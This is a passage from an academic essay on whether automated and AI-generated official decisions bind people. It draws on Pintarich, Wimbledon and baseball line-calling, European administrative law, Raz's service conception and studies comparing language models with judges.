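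*Res judicata* applies to the parties to a case. William Baude, in *The Judgment Power*, argues that American courts' power to bind the parties extends to mistaken judgments, as long as the court had jurisdiction. Whether a court's reasoning should bind everyone else is more controversial. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the US Supreme Court held that Black Americans could not be citizens and that Congress could not ban slavery in the territories. Abraham Lincoln accepted that the ruling decided the case between Scott and the man who held him as a slave, but refused to treat it as a rule that the rest of the government had to follow. Hartnett (1999), in *A Matter of Judgment, Not a Matter of Opinion*, defends a similar distinction between a court's judgment and the opinion that explains it.

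Alexander and Schauer think that officials should follow the Supreme Court's reasoning too. People disagree about what the law should be, and a law gives them a content-independent reason to obey it because it settles what they are to do, even if many of them think it is a bad law. But they also disagree about what the law means, and unless someone settles that, the law settles little. So whatever reason people have to obey a law they think is bad is also a reason to follow a court they think has misread it. Alexander (2026), in *A Wonderful Professional Relationship Surpassed Only by a Personal One*, an essay he wrote after Schauer's death, repeats their conclusion that officials should follow judges' interpretations "despite the fact that they may be incorrect".

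They allowed for exceptions, since a settlement can be so bad that having none would be better. They thought that Lincoln may have had a stronger reason to reject *Dred Scott* than to follow it. They also accepted that an authority can be right to demand obedience from someone who is right to refuse. Too many people who feel sure they are right are wrong, so the authority has good reason to penalise everyone who disobeys, including the few who are right. Alexander calls this "the gap", and he doubts that any legal system can close it. If the claimant kept refusing to pay after September, the agency might be justified in collecting the money and she might be justified in not cooperating.

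The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron agrees that people who disagree need some way to settle what to do. But *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (Waldron, 2006) argues that in a working democracy, elected legislatures have a better claim than unelected judges to settle disagreements about rights. Waldron is writing about courts that strike down statutes, and his case for legislatures doesn't extend to calculating the claimant's debt. His underlying objection still applies to her case, because the need for somebody to have the last word doesn't determine who it should be. A coin toss would settle the debt as firmly as a tribunal, and faster, so people who prefer the tribunal must value something besides settlement, such as its accuracy or the chance it gives her to be heard.

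Alexander and Schauer claimed that the Supreme Court was the body best equipped to settle constitutional questions. They later conceded that their case was partly empirical, since it depends on whether people make fewer mistakes over time by treating rulings as conclusive than by using their own judgement. An agency that wanted to make a program's output final would need the same kind of evidence about the program.

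### Before and after the last appeal

The judges' argument for provisional obedience depends on a correction still to come, so it no longer applies once the last appeal is over. After 15 September no one will review the claimant's debt again, and the decision needs a different justification. Defenders of finality usually give three reasons, which can hold even if the ruling was wrong: she had a fair chance to make her case, another hearing would probably cost more than it was worth, and both sides need to be able to treat the matter as closed.

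An agency can therefore err by giving a reason that is valid at one stage of a case but not at the current one. If it refused in May to recheck the figure because disputes have to end at some point, it would be relying on finality before any review had taken place. If it told her in October not to worry because the appeal system catches mistakes, it would be relying on a correction that was no longer possible.

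If the claimant was ill in March and missed her first deadline, the law would treat the program's unchecked figure much like a ruling after a full hearing, but the case for making it final is weaker. She had a chance to be heard only in theory, and nobody has formed a judgement that deserves respect. The only remaining reason for finality is the value of closing the file, which would be the same for any figure the program produced.

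### Tennis without line judges

Professional sport is a useful test of these ideas because machines there already give final rulings in public. TribLive reports that from 2007 to 2024, players at Wimbledon could challenge a call by a line judge or the umpire, and an electronic review decided whether the ball was in. In 2025 the organisers replaced the line judges with live electronic line calling and abolished challenges. According to RNZ (2025), the system uses more than 450 cameras across 18 courts. Software works out from the images where each ball landed, and a recorded voice calls "out" if it landed beyond the line. If the ball was in, the players hear nothing. eNCA's *Wimbledon line-calling tech malfunctions* (2025) reports that every event on the men's tour used such technology by then, though the French Open kept its line judges.

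On 6 July 2025 Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was playing Sonay Kartal on Centre Court. At 4-4 in the first set she had a point to win the game, and Kartal hit a backhand that clearly went long, but no call came. The umpire, Nico Helwerth, stopped play, consulted the review official and had the players replay the point. Kartal won the game. Pavlyuchenkova, who went on to win the match, complained that the game had been "stolen" from her, according to BBC's *'Human error'*.

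The organisers first said that the system had been off for that one point, then found that operators had accidentally turned it off on part of the court for a whole game. Gulf News' *Wimbledon apologises to Pavlyuchenkova and Kartal for line-call error* quotes their statement that the system had missed three calls. The umpire had made two of them himself without knowing that it was off. AFP's *Wimbledon blames 'human error' for embarrassing line-calling glitch* (2025) reports that the error came to light only when the system failed to call the long backhand. KSL's *Wimbledon blames human error for a mistake by the tech* reports that the club afterwards removed the operators' ability to switch off the tracking by hand.

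Under the rules of tennis, Kartal lost that point when her shot landed out, so the decision to replay it was wrong. The decision was also final, so Kartal kept the game even though the club apologised to both players. In a game of scorer's discretion, where the score is whatever the scorer decides, the decision could not have been wrong and the club would have had no reason to apologise.

The design made the failure hard to notice, because silence could mean either that the ball was in or that the system was off. A fault that stops play is a nuisance, but it is less likely to produce a wrong ruling because everyone knows that something has broken. Reuters' *عطل تقني يوقف تصفيات ويمبلدون* (2026) reports that a line-calling fault halted play on every court during Wimbledon's qualifying rounds on 24 June 2026, the second disruption that week.

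### Baseball's ball-strike challenges

Under the automated ball-strike system that Major League Baseball introduced in the 2026 season, the umpire behind home plate still calls each pitch a ball or a strike. The batter, pitcher or catcher can then challenge the call, and the system judges the pitch again. According to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026), each team starts with two challenges and loses one only if the system upholds the umpire. A team that has none left gets one for each extra inning.

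The league first had to redefine the strike zone so that a machine could measure it. The traditional zone depends on where a batter's shoulders, waist and knees are as he prepares to swing. According to the *ABS Dashboard* (2026) on Baseball Savant, the league's statistics site, the new zone is 17 inches wide, runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height, and applies as the ball crosses the middle of the plate. For a six-foot batter, it extends from about 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground. Part of the machine's apparent accuracy comes from this rule change, since players can no longer argue about where a crouching batter's knees were.

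Players made 10,557 challenges in the regular season, or 4.35 per game, and won 5,686 of them, according to Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. Batters did better in the playoffs, and teams challenged more often, according to Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026).

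The 54% success rate covers only the calls that players challenged. These are an unusual sample, because players challenge calls they think are mistaken and lose something if a challenge fails. The rate therefore does not mean that umpires get half their calls wrong. Similarly, a high success rate in appeals against benefit decisions could reflect either poor decisions or appellants who choose carefully what to appeal.

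Many wrong calls also go unchallenged. A player has a second or two to decide whether to use a challenge, and if he doesn't challenge in time, the call stands. Baseball Savant (2026) keeps a tally of "overturns not taken", incorrect calls that a player could have challenged but didn't. The league thus publishes a count of final rulings that its own equipment shows to be wrong, but it does not go back and change the results.

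### Why players accept the machines

Players do not necessarily like these systems. At Wimbledon in 2025, Karen Khachanov said the courts felt too big without line judges and that players felt lonely, RNZ reported. Baseball players seem happier, and 107.5 The Game's *MLB stars praise ABS for more than just accuracy* (2026) suggests that accuracy is only part of the reason. But accepting a ruling, whether provisionally or as final, only requires players to keep playing, and even the critics do that after rulings they dislike.

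They have good reasons for doing so, which people on benefits mostly lack. The rule is precise, and whether a ball crossed a line is a physical fact that cameras can measure within a small margin of error. Some questions about benefits are like this, such as how much an employer paid someone in May, but how much care an older person needs is not. An agency could rewrite its rules so that a program could measure everything, as baseball did with the strike zone. The change did little harm to baseball, but a care agency could end up with a form like the home-care one that recorded an amputee as having no foot problems.

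Athletes also choose to enter a competition whose rules they know in advance. Professionals have less choice than amateurs, since a tennis player who refused electronic line calling would have to give up most of the tour. Still, they have far more choice than someone who needs a benefit to pay the rent, or someone the police stop because a program matched his face to a photograph.

The stakes also differ. One bad line call rarely decides a match, and over a season a player can expect to gain from some errors and lose from others. A family that loses a month's income does not get it back through a lucky mistake in someone else's case. If the police search an innocent man, he may later get an apology, but no review can undo the search.

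A baseball game stops for the few seconds a challenge takes, but the claimant has to live on the reduced payment for five months while she waits for the tribunal. Wimbledon is closer to her situation, because its players have had no right to challenge the system's calls since 2025. Pavlyuchenkova had to rely on the umpire to notice that something was wrong.

Hart's scorer also has the advantage of not being a player, so he gains nothing by miscounting a goal. The benefits agency both calculates the claimant's debt and collects it, so it is like a scorer who plays for one of the sides. The tribunal is neutral, but it does not review the figure until August.

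## Whether a machine's output counts as an official decision

Judges developed the presumption of validity for decisions that people had made. In *Kirland*, Dr Diliza approved the two hospitals under political pressure, but as acting head of the department, she had the power to approve them. Nobody at the benefits agency reviewed the claimant's alleged $3,000 debt before the letter went out. If no official decided that the claimant owes the money, there may be no decision for the presumption to apply to.

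### A letter that nobody had read

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia had to decide whether a computer-generated letter was a decision. Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late and owed about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest. In November 2014, his accountant asked the tax office to cancel all the interest. After speaking to both men in early December, Mr Celantano, the officer handling the request, thought Pintarich would pay the tax first while the office considered the interest. Pintarich may have thought that one lump sum would settle everything.

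Celantano keyed some details into a program that filled in standard letters. The program produced a letter in a Deputy Commissioner's name, agreeing to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and describing this as a payout figure that included estimated interest. Celantano did not read the letter before it went out, and he could not explain in court how the sentence about interest had got into it. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him that the letter was a mistake, and in May 2016 it cancelled only a very small part of the interest.

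Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to cancel the interest and could not use it again. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, the majority, agreed that on the letter's natural reading the lump sum would clear the whole debt, but they ruled against him. In their view, a decision to cancel interest required both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and some outward expression of it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, and he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel so much.

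The majority took this test from a case about whether a refugee tribunal member could still reconsider a ruling he had signed and handed to the registry. Everyone in that case accepted that the member had made up his mind. Justice Kerr, dissenting in *Pintarich*, thought the test was a poor guide when an officer's letter did not match his thoughts. He asked instead whether the officer was doing his normal job and whether the world at large would take the result for a decision. He compared Celantano to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a typing error and signs it unread. Kerr accepted that people could safely ignore some official-looking documents, such as a tax demand from a dog catcher.

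Kerr also thought that the majority's test was going out of date, because Australian departments already used software to make decisions in bulk. The majority conceded that the result might seem unfair but expected such cases to be rare, which Kerr doubted. He pointed out that the bank had also relied on the letter. In Forsyth's terms, the bank was a second actor, and it had lent money because of an official act that the court now said had never happened. In October 2018, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018). *'It is a bad look'*, a journal article about the case, takes its title from a senior tax officer's description of the refusal to cancel the interest.

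The ruling in *Pintarich* does not establish that a program can never make a decision. Both sides accepted that the interest could be cancelled only by a decision, and the statute required the tax office to be satisfied of certain things first. Pintarich also raised two promising arguments too late: that the letter had created a contract, and that the office could not go back on a promise he had relied on. Still, the ruling is in tension with *Kirland*, where a department lost after arguing that its own approval was a "non-decision". Dr Diliza meant to approve the hospitals, whereas Celantano did not mean to cancel the interest. But Kirland and Pintarich could not know what the officials intended, and each had an official letter and no obvious reason to doubt it.

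### When an agency denies having decided

The claimant could try to use the majority's test against the agency. No official reached a conclusion about her, so under that test the letter is not a decision and cannot make her owe anything. This argument might not help her for long, because some statutes make an overpayment a debt as soon as it occurs, in which case the letter is only notice of the debt. And if the law allows her to appeal only against a decision, she could lose her right to appeal by succeeding with this argument.

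A Dutch authority used the same reasoning to block a challenge. In 2020 a man applied online for help with his housing costs during the COVID-19 pandemic. The website told him his costs were too low and would not let him finish the form. He objected, using a screenshot, and the authority replied that a screenshot was not a decision. The District Court of Amsterdam ruled in 2022 that it was, because the message was meant to refuse him the money and gave a reason. Zußner, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the ruling in *Case 1*, part of a comparative study of automated administration in the *Italian Journal of Public Law*.

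For the study, lawyers from several countries considered a similar invented case in which a website tells a restaurant owner that she is not eligible for a €5,000 bonus. The German contributors, Cristina Fraenkel-Haeberle and Charlotte Langer, thought the on-screen message could be read as mere information, but concluded that a court would treat it as an administrative act because the office considered the matter closed and did not intend to decide it separately. In *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, Conticelli reports that many contributors did not consider the form of the refusal the main issue.

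The tax office and the Dutch authority each denied having made a decision, one to escape a promise and the other to escape a challenge. Kerr's test seems better because it leaves agencies less room to do this. It also needn't settle both whether a person can challenge an output and whether she must accept it in the meantime. Calling an output a decision normally implies both, but the first is much easier to justify. In the study's concluding chapter, *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, Ferrari Zumbini (2026) found no country that exempted machine-made decisions from judicial review.

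### Statutes that supply an author

A legislature can avoid the problem in *Pintarich* by enacting a deeming provision, which treats a program's output as an official's decision. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows a minister's decision to be made by an officer or by a computer for whose operation an officer is responsible. Australian social security law treats a program's output as the department head's decision if she arranged for the program's use. Spain attributes automated acts to the public authority concerned, and Austrian federal tax law treats them as approved because they come from the authority's own computer system, according to Ferrari Zumbini.

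Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills, sets out the current approach in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026). A system needs express legislative authority to make a decision under a statute, and somebody, usually a minister or the head of the agency, must be ultimately responsible for the decision. The usual wording is that the decision is "taken to be made by" that person. The office also tells departments to work out how any power to replace the system's decision fits with the right to have it reviewed.

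A deeming provision legally makes an automated decision an official's own, but the decision can still be unlawful. Even if the law treated the automated cancellations of Australian job seekers' payments as the department head's own decisions, she had not exercised the discretion that the statute required.

The Australian government's 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disability support, would let the scheme's chief executive arrange for computer programs to exercise discretion, make evaluative judgements or form a "state of mind". Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, told a Senate committee that they knew of no precedent for this in Australian law. They thought the bill should generally leave such judgements to people, except where the discretion clearly benefits the person affected, and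 warned that the bill would narrow people's rights to have automated decisions reviewed. The government said it aimed to make the service faster and better. An amendment proposed in July would make the agency that runs the scheme publish details of some automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment* (2026).

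The phrase "state of mind" would supply in law the mental process that the *Pintarich* majority found missing. But the law presumably requires an official to be satisfied of something so that she will think about it, and no statute can make a program's output the result of her thinking. A statute can only drop the requirement. A legislature would be more candid if it said that it no longer requires anyone to consider the individual case, and then defended that choice.

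Australia has added provisions like these one statute at a time. Brennan and colleagues report that there were 46 by 2024, many without safeguards. A royal commission into Robodebt, a scheme that unlawfully raised welfare debts from averaged income data, had already called for a consistent framework in 2023. The government consulted the public between November 2024 and January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). In July 2026 it said the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework (Pollock, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026). There was still no such law on 7 September, when Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill. It would require agencies to disclose their systems, let people override high-risk decisions and offer a quick review (Chaney, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*,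 2026).

### Germany, France and Italy

Under Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue an administrative act entirely by machine only if a law permits it and the authority has neither discretion (a choice between lawful outcomes) nor a margin of judgement in applying an uncertain legal term. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer explain that legislators did not trust software to weigh competing considerations or interpret ambiguous words, and wanted full automation only where the facts led to a single lawful result.

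An output that breaks these conditions may still count as a decision. In the restaurant case, the two German authors first concluded that the message was an administrative act and only then asked whether the law allowed the authority to automate it. This implies that a forbidden automated act could still bind its recipient until someone annulled it, unless the defect was serious and obvious enough to make it void. German law therefore restricts automation without making human thought part of the definition of a decision. For benefits, a separate and looser provision, section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code, allows full automation unless something about the case calls for an official to handle it.

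In France, senators challenged a law that let agencies base individual decisions on an algorithm alone. The Constitutional Council upheld it on 12 June 2018, reasoning that the algorithm would only apply rules and criteria that the agency had defined in advance. The Council also relied on several safeguards. For example, the agency had to tell people that it had used an algorithm, and it could not decide an appeal by algorithm alone. It also had to control the system and any changes to it well enough to explain to each person, in detail, how the system had handled her case. The Council concluded that an agency may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. Maximilien Lanna, the study's French contributor, reads this to mean that if an agency cannot explain a machine-learning system, it can use the system only to support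 a human decision.

The Italian Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, considered a program that the education ministry used to assign teachers to posts. Some teachers complained that it had sent them to distant provinces while colleagues ranked below them got the posts they wanted. In ruling 2270 of April 2019, the court welcomed automation for large numbers of routine cases. But it held that the program's rule was an administrative rule like any other, so people had to be able to understand it and courts had to be able to review it. The teachers won because nobody could work out how the program had assigned the posts.

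In that ruling the court also said that the program's rule had to give a definite answer for every possible case, leaving no discretion to the machine. Further rulings in December 2019 were more permissive and accepted automation even in discretionary decisions, provided that the decision remained attributable to the body that held the power and that this body could check that the program's results were logical and lawful. Stefano D'Ancona, the Italian contributor to *Case 1*, notes that the courts have worked out a solution only for rule-based programs, and that machine learning remains a harder problem. Italy's Law 132 of 2025 is more restrictive, making AI a support tool and leaving a person solely responsible for the decision. Ferrari Zumbini thinks this effectively rules out fully automated acts, though it is unclear how agencies will apply it.

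### Approving a system and approving its outputs

All of these laws rest on the assumption that approving a system can sometimes count as approving its output. The assumption is reasonable for a program with fixed rules. An official who approves the rule "if recorded wages exceed the limit, reduce the benefit by half of the excess" has in effect decided every case in advance. She does not know who the claimants will be, but she could work out each result by hand from their wage records. Even if a record is wrong, the program has done what she approved.

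If a coding fault made the program deduct the whole excess instead of half, the output would contradict the rule she approved. A broadly worded deeming provision might still make the output her decision, since such a provision covers whatever the program does. But the agency could no longer defend the output by pointing to her choice.

The official who approves a system may not have made the important choices in it. Ferrari Zumbini discusses a town that asks a company to design software for planning bus routes. Someone has to weigh a shorter average journey against a longer walk for a few residents. If the company delivers a single plan and the town accepts it, a technician may have made that choice without anyone noticing. Ferrari Zumbini suggests that the town ask for several plans with different priorities and choose between them. The town's approval would then cover the compromise as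 well as the software.

An official who uses a system that learns from data may know only how well it performed in tests. Sales observes that even well-informed humans cannot predict some of these systems' outputs, so the machine seems to come between any human agency and the result. An official who approves a model with a 3% error rate has accepted that some people will receive wrong decisions, but she has not formed a view about any of those people and could not say beforehand what result the model would give for a particular file.

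The difficulty is greater when the same file can produce different results, as can happen with a language model that chooses its words partly at random. Suppose an agency gave such a model the claimant's records, and each run had a 10% chance of reporting an overpayment and leaving her with a debt. If an employee could rerun the model until it reported one, that chance would rise to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, within ten independent runs. The employee's choice of when to stop would then be the real decision. The agency could prevent this by counting only the first run, or by fixing the settings so that the same file always gave the same answer. Under the second option, whether she got a debt would still depend on which settings the agency happened to choose.

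The French ban on self-revising algorithms would not necessarily apply to this model, since a language model can give different answers without changing its rules. The duty to explain how the model handled each case would probably be a bigger obstacle.

Human officials also disagree with one another, and the law allows this where it gives them discretion. Two officials might reasonably differ over whether a job seeker had a good excuse, and each would be using a power the legislature gave her. But if two runs of the system give different figures for an overpayment, at least one is wrong, just as it would be if two clerks had done the sums. Chance is acceptable where the law provides for it, as in a lottery for school places, because nobody is entitled to a particular result, but a claimant is entitled to the correct figure.

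### Arbitration by agreement

An output can have authority even if no one could have predicted it. People who agree to arbitration, in which a private person settles their dispute, accept in advance a ruling that neither side can foresee. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers such disputes, introduced an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that can be settled on documents alone. Both sides must choose to use it.

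The association developed the system using past construction awards. The system summarises each side's claims and lets the parties check the summaries for accuracy. It then analyses the evidence and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues the final award.

An award made this way is probably as enforceable as any other if the arbitrator really reviews it. Under the US Federal Arbitration Act, a court confirms an award unless it finds one of a few serious faults, such as fraud, bias or an arbitrator who exceeded his powers. A mistake about the facts or the contract is not normally enough. The parties' agreement to use the system would also make it hard for the loser to object to its role. That agreement would not cover a case where the parties chose a human arbitrator who then secretly relied on a machine. In 2025 John LaPaglia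 asked a federal court in California to set aside an award in favour of the games company Valve, alleging that the arbitrator had used ChatGPT to write it.

An arbitration award made by software alone would be more open to legal challenge. The American arbitration statute does not expressly require an arbitrator to be human, but it refers to arbitrators' corruption and misbehaviour, which suggests that its drafters had people in mind. French law requires arbitrators in domestic arbitrations to be natural persons. Under the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing foreign awards, courts can refuse to enforce an award if the procedure departed from the parties' agreement or if enforcement would violate public policy.

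A builder and a supplier who choose the AI arbitrator accept the risk of a bad award for themselves in return for a cheaper and faster result. The benefits agency, which also saves money by using the program, accepted the risk of a bad figure on the claimant's behalf and without her agreement. If she is to bear that risk, the authority to impose it has to come from legislation, which raises the separate question of democratic authorisation. Some arbitration is not much more voluntary, as when a company puts an arbitration clause in terms of service that few customers read.

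### Which outputs should bind people until review

Under the presumption of validity, people are expected to accept decisions that may be mistaken because someone with the power to decide made them. A program's output has a good claim to the same treatment if legislation allows the agency to automate that type of decision, an identifiable office answers for it, and the output follows from rules that office fixed beforehand. If the claimant's letter meets these conditions, she is bound from 1 March even if the program used another woman's wages, just as she would be if a clerk had picked up the wrong file.

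The claim is much weaker where the statute requires judgement and nobody exercised any. A court might still treat the output as effective until someone challenges it, as the German approach suggests. But the agency cannot fairly ask for the respect given to an office-holder's choice in *Kirland*, because the person with the power to decide never used it. When an agency discovers such outputs, it should withdraw the harmful ones without waiting for hundreds of people to appeal. The same is true where the agency had no legal authority to automate the decision.

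If a model could have reached either result on the same file, its answer should count only as a suggestion. It should have no effect until an official has examined the case, had a real opportunity to reject the answer, and adopted it as her own.

Letters that benefit people need a different rule. The tax office chose the software, wrote the templates and could have checked the letter, while Pintarich and his bank could do little except read it. An agency in that position should have to honour such a letter until it has the letter set aside or withdraws it under a legal power that takes account of the person's reliance. Under the majority's test, the people who trusted the tax office bore the consequences of its carelessness.

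The claimant may not be able to tell from her letter which of these situations she is in. French law helps by requiring agencies to say in a decision when they based it on an algorithm. Lanna reports that since July 2020 people have been able to have an automated decision annulled if it doesn't say this. The claimant would still have to go to court, but she could see the defect in the letter without knowing anything about the program.

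## Whether a machine can give people reason to obey

The law can require the claimant to repay $3,000 without giving her any moral reason to do it. The relevant kind of moral reason would come from practical authority, the standing to give people reasons to act by telling them what to do. Philosophers usually think of one person having this authority over another. But on Joseph Raz's account, probably the most influential, authority depends largely on whether people do better by following directives than by using their own judgement, and a program could conceivably meet that condition.

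### The service conception

Raz called his account the service conception because he thought an authority's job was to help people do what they already have reason to do. The account consists of three theses and a condition.

The dependence thesis holds that an authority should base its directives mainly on reasons that already apply to the people who must follow them. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. The members want the club to run well, so the board should decide with that in mind.

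The claimant has a reason to return money she was never due, and a program that worked out the debt from her actual wages could satisfy this thesis. *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, by the Canadian legal scholar Hugo Cyr, lists ways such a program could fall short. Programmers may code the wrong rule, or the program may put her circumstances in the wrong legal category. A system that learned from past cases may rely on a coincidence in the data. It may also have records of people who used public assistance but none of people who paid for similar help through private insurance. Cyr also asks what the designers trained the system to optimise. If they had tuned it to recover as much money as possible, its figures would depend more on the agency's budget than on what she owed.

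Under the pre-emption thesis, a directive replaces the reasons it was meant to reflect. A club member shouldn't weigh the ban against the fun her children would have on an inflatable slide, because weighing that was the board's job. Raz calls a reason not to act on certain other reasons "exclusionary". People can still think what they like, since an exclusionary reason restricts only their actions. If the agency has authority over the debt, the claimant's payslips do not by themselves entitle her to refuse, since the agency was supposed to take her wages into account.

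Cyr argues that fair procedure may require an explanation of how the program reached its figure, even though people who accept an authority do not check its reasons each time.

The normal justification thesis offers a test of whether the agency has authority at all. According to the thesis, the usual way to establish authority over someone is to show that she would probably comply better with the reasons that apply to her by treating the directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* (Star and Delmas, 2011) illustrates this with a speed limit. A driver who keeps to it will probably drive more safely over the years than one who works out a safe speed for each stretch of road. Expertise is one way to meet the test, but Raz thought that the case for governments rests largely on their ability to coordinate people, which requires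 that most people actually obey them.

Finally, the independence condition limits authority to matters where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. A program might predict better than a woman could which of two men she would be happier with, but she would still have good reason to make that choice herself. People have no comparable reason to calculate an overpayment themselves.

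Cyr thinks that some decisions need a particular kind of decision-maker even when the person affected has no claim to decide for herself. He calls these decisions "existential", a term he also used in *Functional and Existential Authorities* (Cyr 2015), and contrasts them with "functional" ones, where only the result matters. A community may care less about whether an existential decision is right than about whether it is the community's own, or whether a responsible moral agent made it. In Cyr's view, an issue is existential only because people treat it that way. One country might insist that a human sentence every offender, while another might let a program impose minor fines.

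### Deferring always and deferring selectively

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system is right in 99% of ordinary cases but only 60% of unusual ones, and that one case in ten is unusual. A careful person working alone is right 85% of the time in both kinds of case.

| What she does | Right in ordinary cases | Right in unusual cases | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never defers | 85% | 85% | 85% |
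| Always defers | 99% | 60% | 95.1% |
| Defers only in ordinary cases | 99% | 85% | 97.6% |

If she always defers, her overall score is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60, or 95.1%. That is far better than never deferring, so if those were her only options, the normal justification thesis would favour the system. But she would do better still by deferring in ordinary cases and using her own judgement in the others. Raz accepted that authority can be piecemeal in this way. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he suggested that a government's authority over the safety of drugs might not extend to an expert pharmacologist. In the example, the system has authority over her only in ordinary cases.

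To gain the extra 2.5 percentage points, she has to know whether her case is unusual. If the probability that it is unusual is *p*, the system has a 0.99 − 0.39*p* chance of being right. This is lower than her own 85% only when *p* is more than about 0.36, so a mild suspicion is not enough reason to rely on her own judgment instead. Disagreeing with the system is not enough reason either. If each question has two possible answers, and she and the system make their mistakes independently, the system is right in about 77% of their disagreements.

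The claimant has her payslips, so she may well be right more than 85% of the time. The parents in the HMRC exercise surely knew where they lived, so HMRC had no authority over them as an expert on that question. It could still have given them a reason to send documents as part of a common procedure for checking.

Cyr also warns that people who rely on automation become complacent and lose their skills. If the person's accuracy in unusual cases dropped from 85% to 60% as a result, she would gain nothing from spotting those cases and might as well always defer. The system would then have more authority over her, even though it was no more accurate.

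### Language models and judges with the same case file

Researchers have gathered some evidence on real accuracy by giving language models cases that human judges had already decided. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran ran two such experiments, reusing other scholars' materials.

The first, described in *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), was an appeal by a military commander convicted of aiding war crimes. The defendant was remorseful and had worked for reconciliation in some versions and was defiant in others. The precedent supported upholding the conviction in half the versions and reversing it in the rest. In the original experiments, 31 US federal judges and 91 law students had decided the appeal. Posner and Saran ran each of the four versions 25 times on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

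GPT-4o followed precedent more closely than the judges did. When the precedent favoured conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while only 40% of the judges upheld it. Over the whole experiment, a precedent for reversal made GPT-4o about 22 percentage points less likely to uphold the conviction, and the defendant's character made no statistically significant difference. The judges showed the opposite pattern, and the students behaved more like the model. Even when Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account, it did not favour the sympathetic defendant.

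These results have several weaknesses. There were 31 judges across four versions, so a few of them could change the percentages considerably. The judges had an hour, and the precedent did not strictly bind them. GPT-4o could not process the longest documents, so it worked from its own summaries. Remorse may also have been relevant, since a judge might treat it as a clue to what the defendant had intended.

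The second experiment, in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran 2026), used a more ordinary case. A passenger badly hurt in a car crash had suffered $750,000 of harm such as pain and disfigurement. Nebraska law allowed her the full amount, while Kansas law at the time capped it at $250,000. The judge had to decide which state's law applied. Wyoming's rule was to apply the law of the state where the crash happened. South Dakota had a looser standard, under which the judge looked for the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The designers took this to mean the state where both parties had lived. The designers varied the rule, the place of the crash, and which party deserved more sympathy, making eight versions.

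GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, 25 for each version. Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched it. The 61 federal judges in the original experiment were right 52% of the time.

The judges' score is less damning than it looks. Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota standard has only one right answer, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate judgement calls. The judges followed the law about 77% of the time in the four Wyoming versions, weighted equally, but about 45% of the time in the South Dakota versions. Only 31% applied the cap, although the law called for it in 46% of their cases, so some may have been trying to do justice to a badly injured woman. They also had only 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult.

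GPT-5's perfect score came from 200 runs on eight versions of one dispute, so it is better evidence of consistency than of accuracy across different kinds of case. Everyone also worked from facts that a court had already found, whereas in the claimant's case the facts are the most likely source of error. A model given another woman's wages could apply benefits law perfectly and still produce a false debt.

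An older model, GPT-4.1, best illustrates piecemeal authority. It was right in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run, apparently because it favoured the state where the parties lived, whatever the law required. Its average of 50% was close to the judges' 52%. That average alone would have given no one a reason to consult it, but a person who knew the pattern could have got every case right by following it in South Dakota and choosing the opposite in Wyoming.

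The models' rigidity may cause more trouble where the law must allow for individual circumstances. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide justly, while the humans balanced the two. Such a model might be very good at calculating overpayments but poor at deciding whether a job seeker had a reasonable excuse.

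A model's accuracy might also depend on how well each side argues. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (2026) describes a test of this in which 20 model set-ups, all given identical prompts, acted as judges and other models of varying ability acted as advocates. If skilled advocacy can sway a model, its accuracy when both sides have good lawyers would be a poor guide to its accuracy in a dispute between an agency and someone who cannot afford a lawyer.

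### Knowing that an authority is legitimate

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz argued that an authority must be knowable to the people subject to it, because they cannot reliably do better by following it unless they can form reliable beliefs about who has authority. They need not have investigated already, as long as a reasonable inquiry would give them the answer. If an agency never measured its program's error rate, or kept the result secret, no inquiry by the claimant could establish whether the program has authority. This may be a common problem. Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* quotes the law professor Daniel Ho saying that "we know surprisingly little" about how legal AI systems perform.

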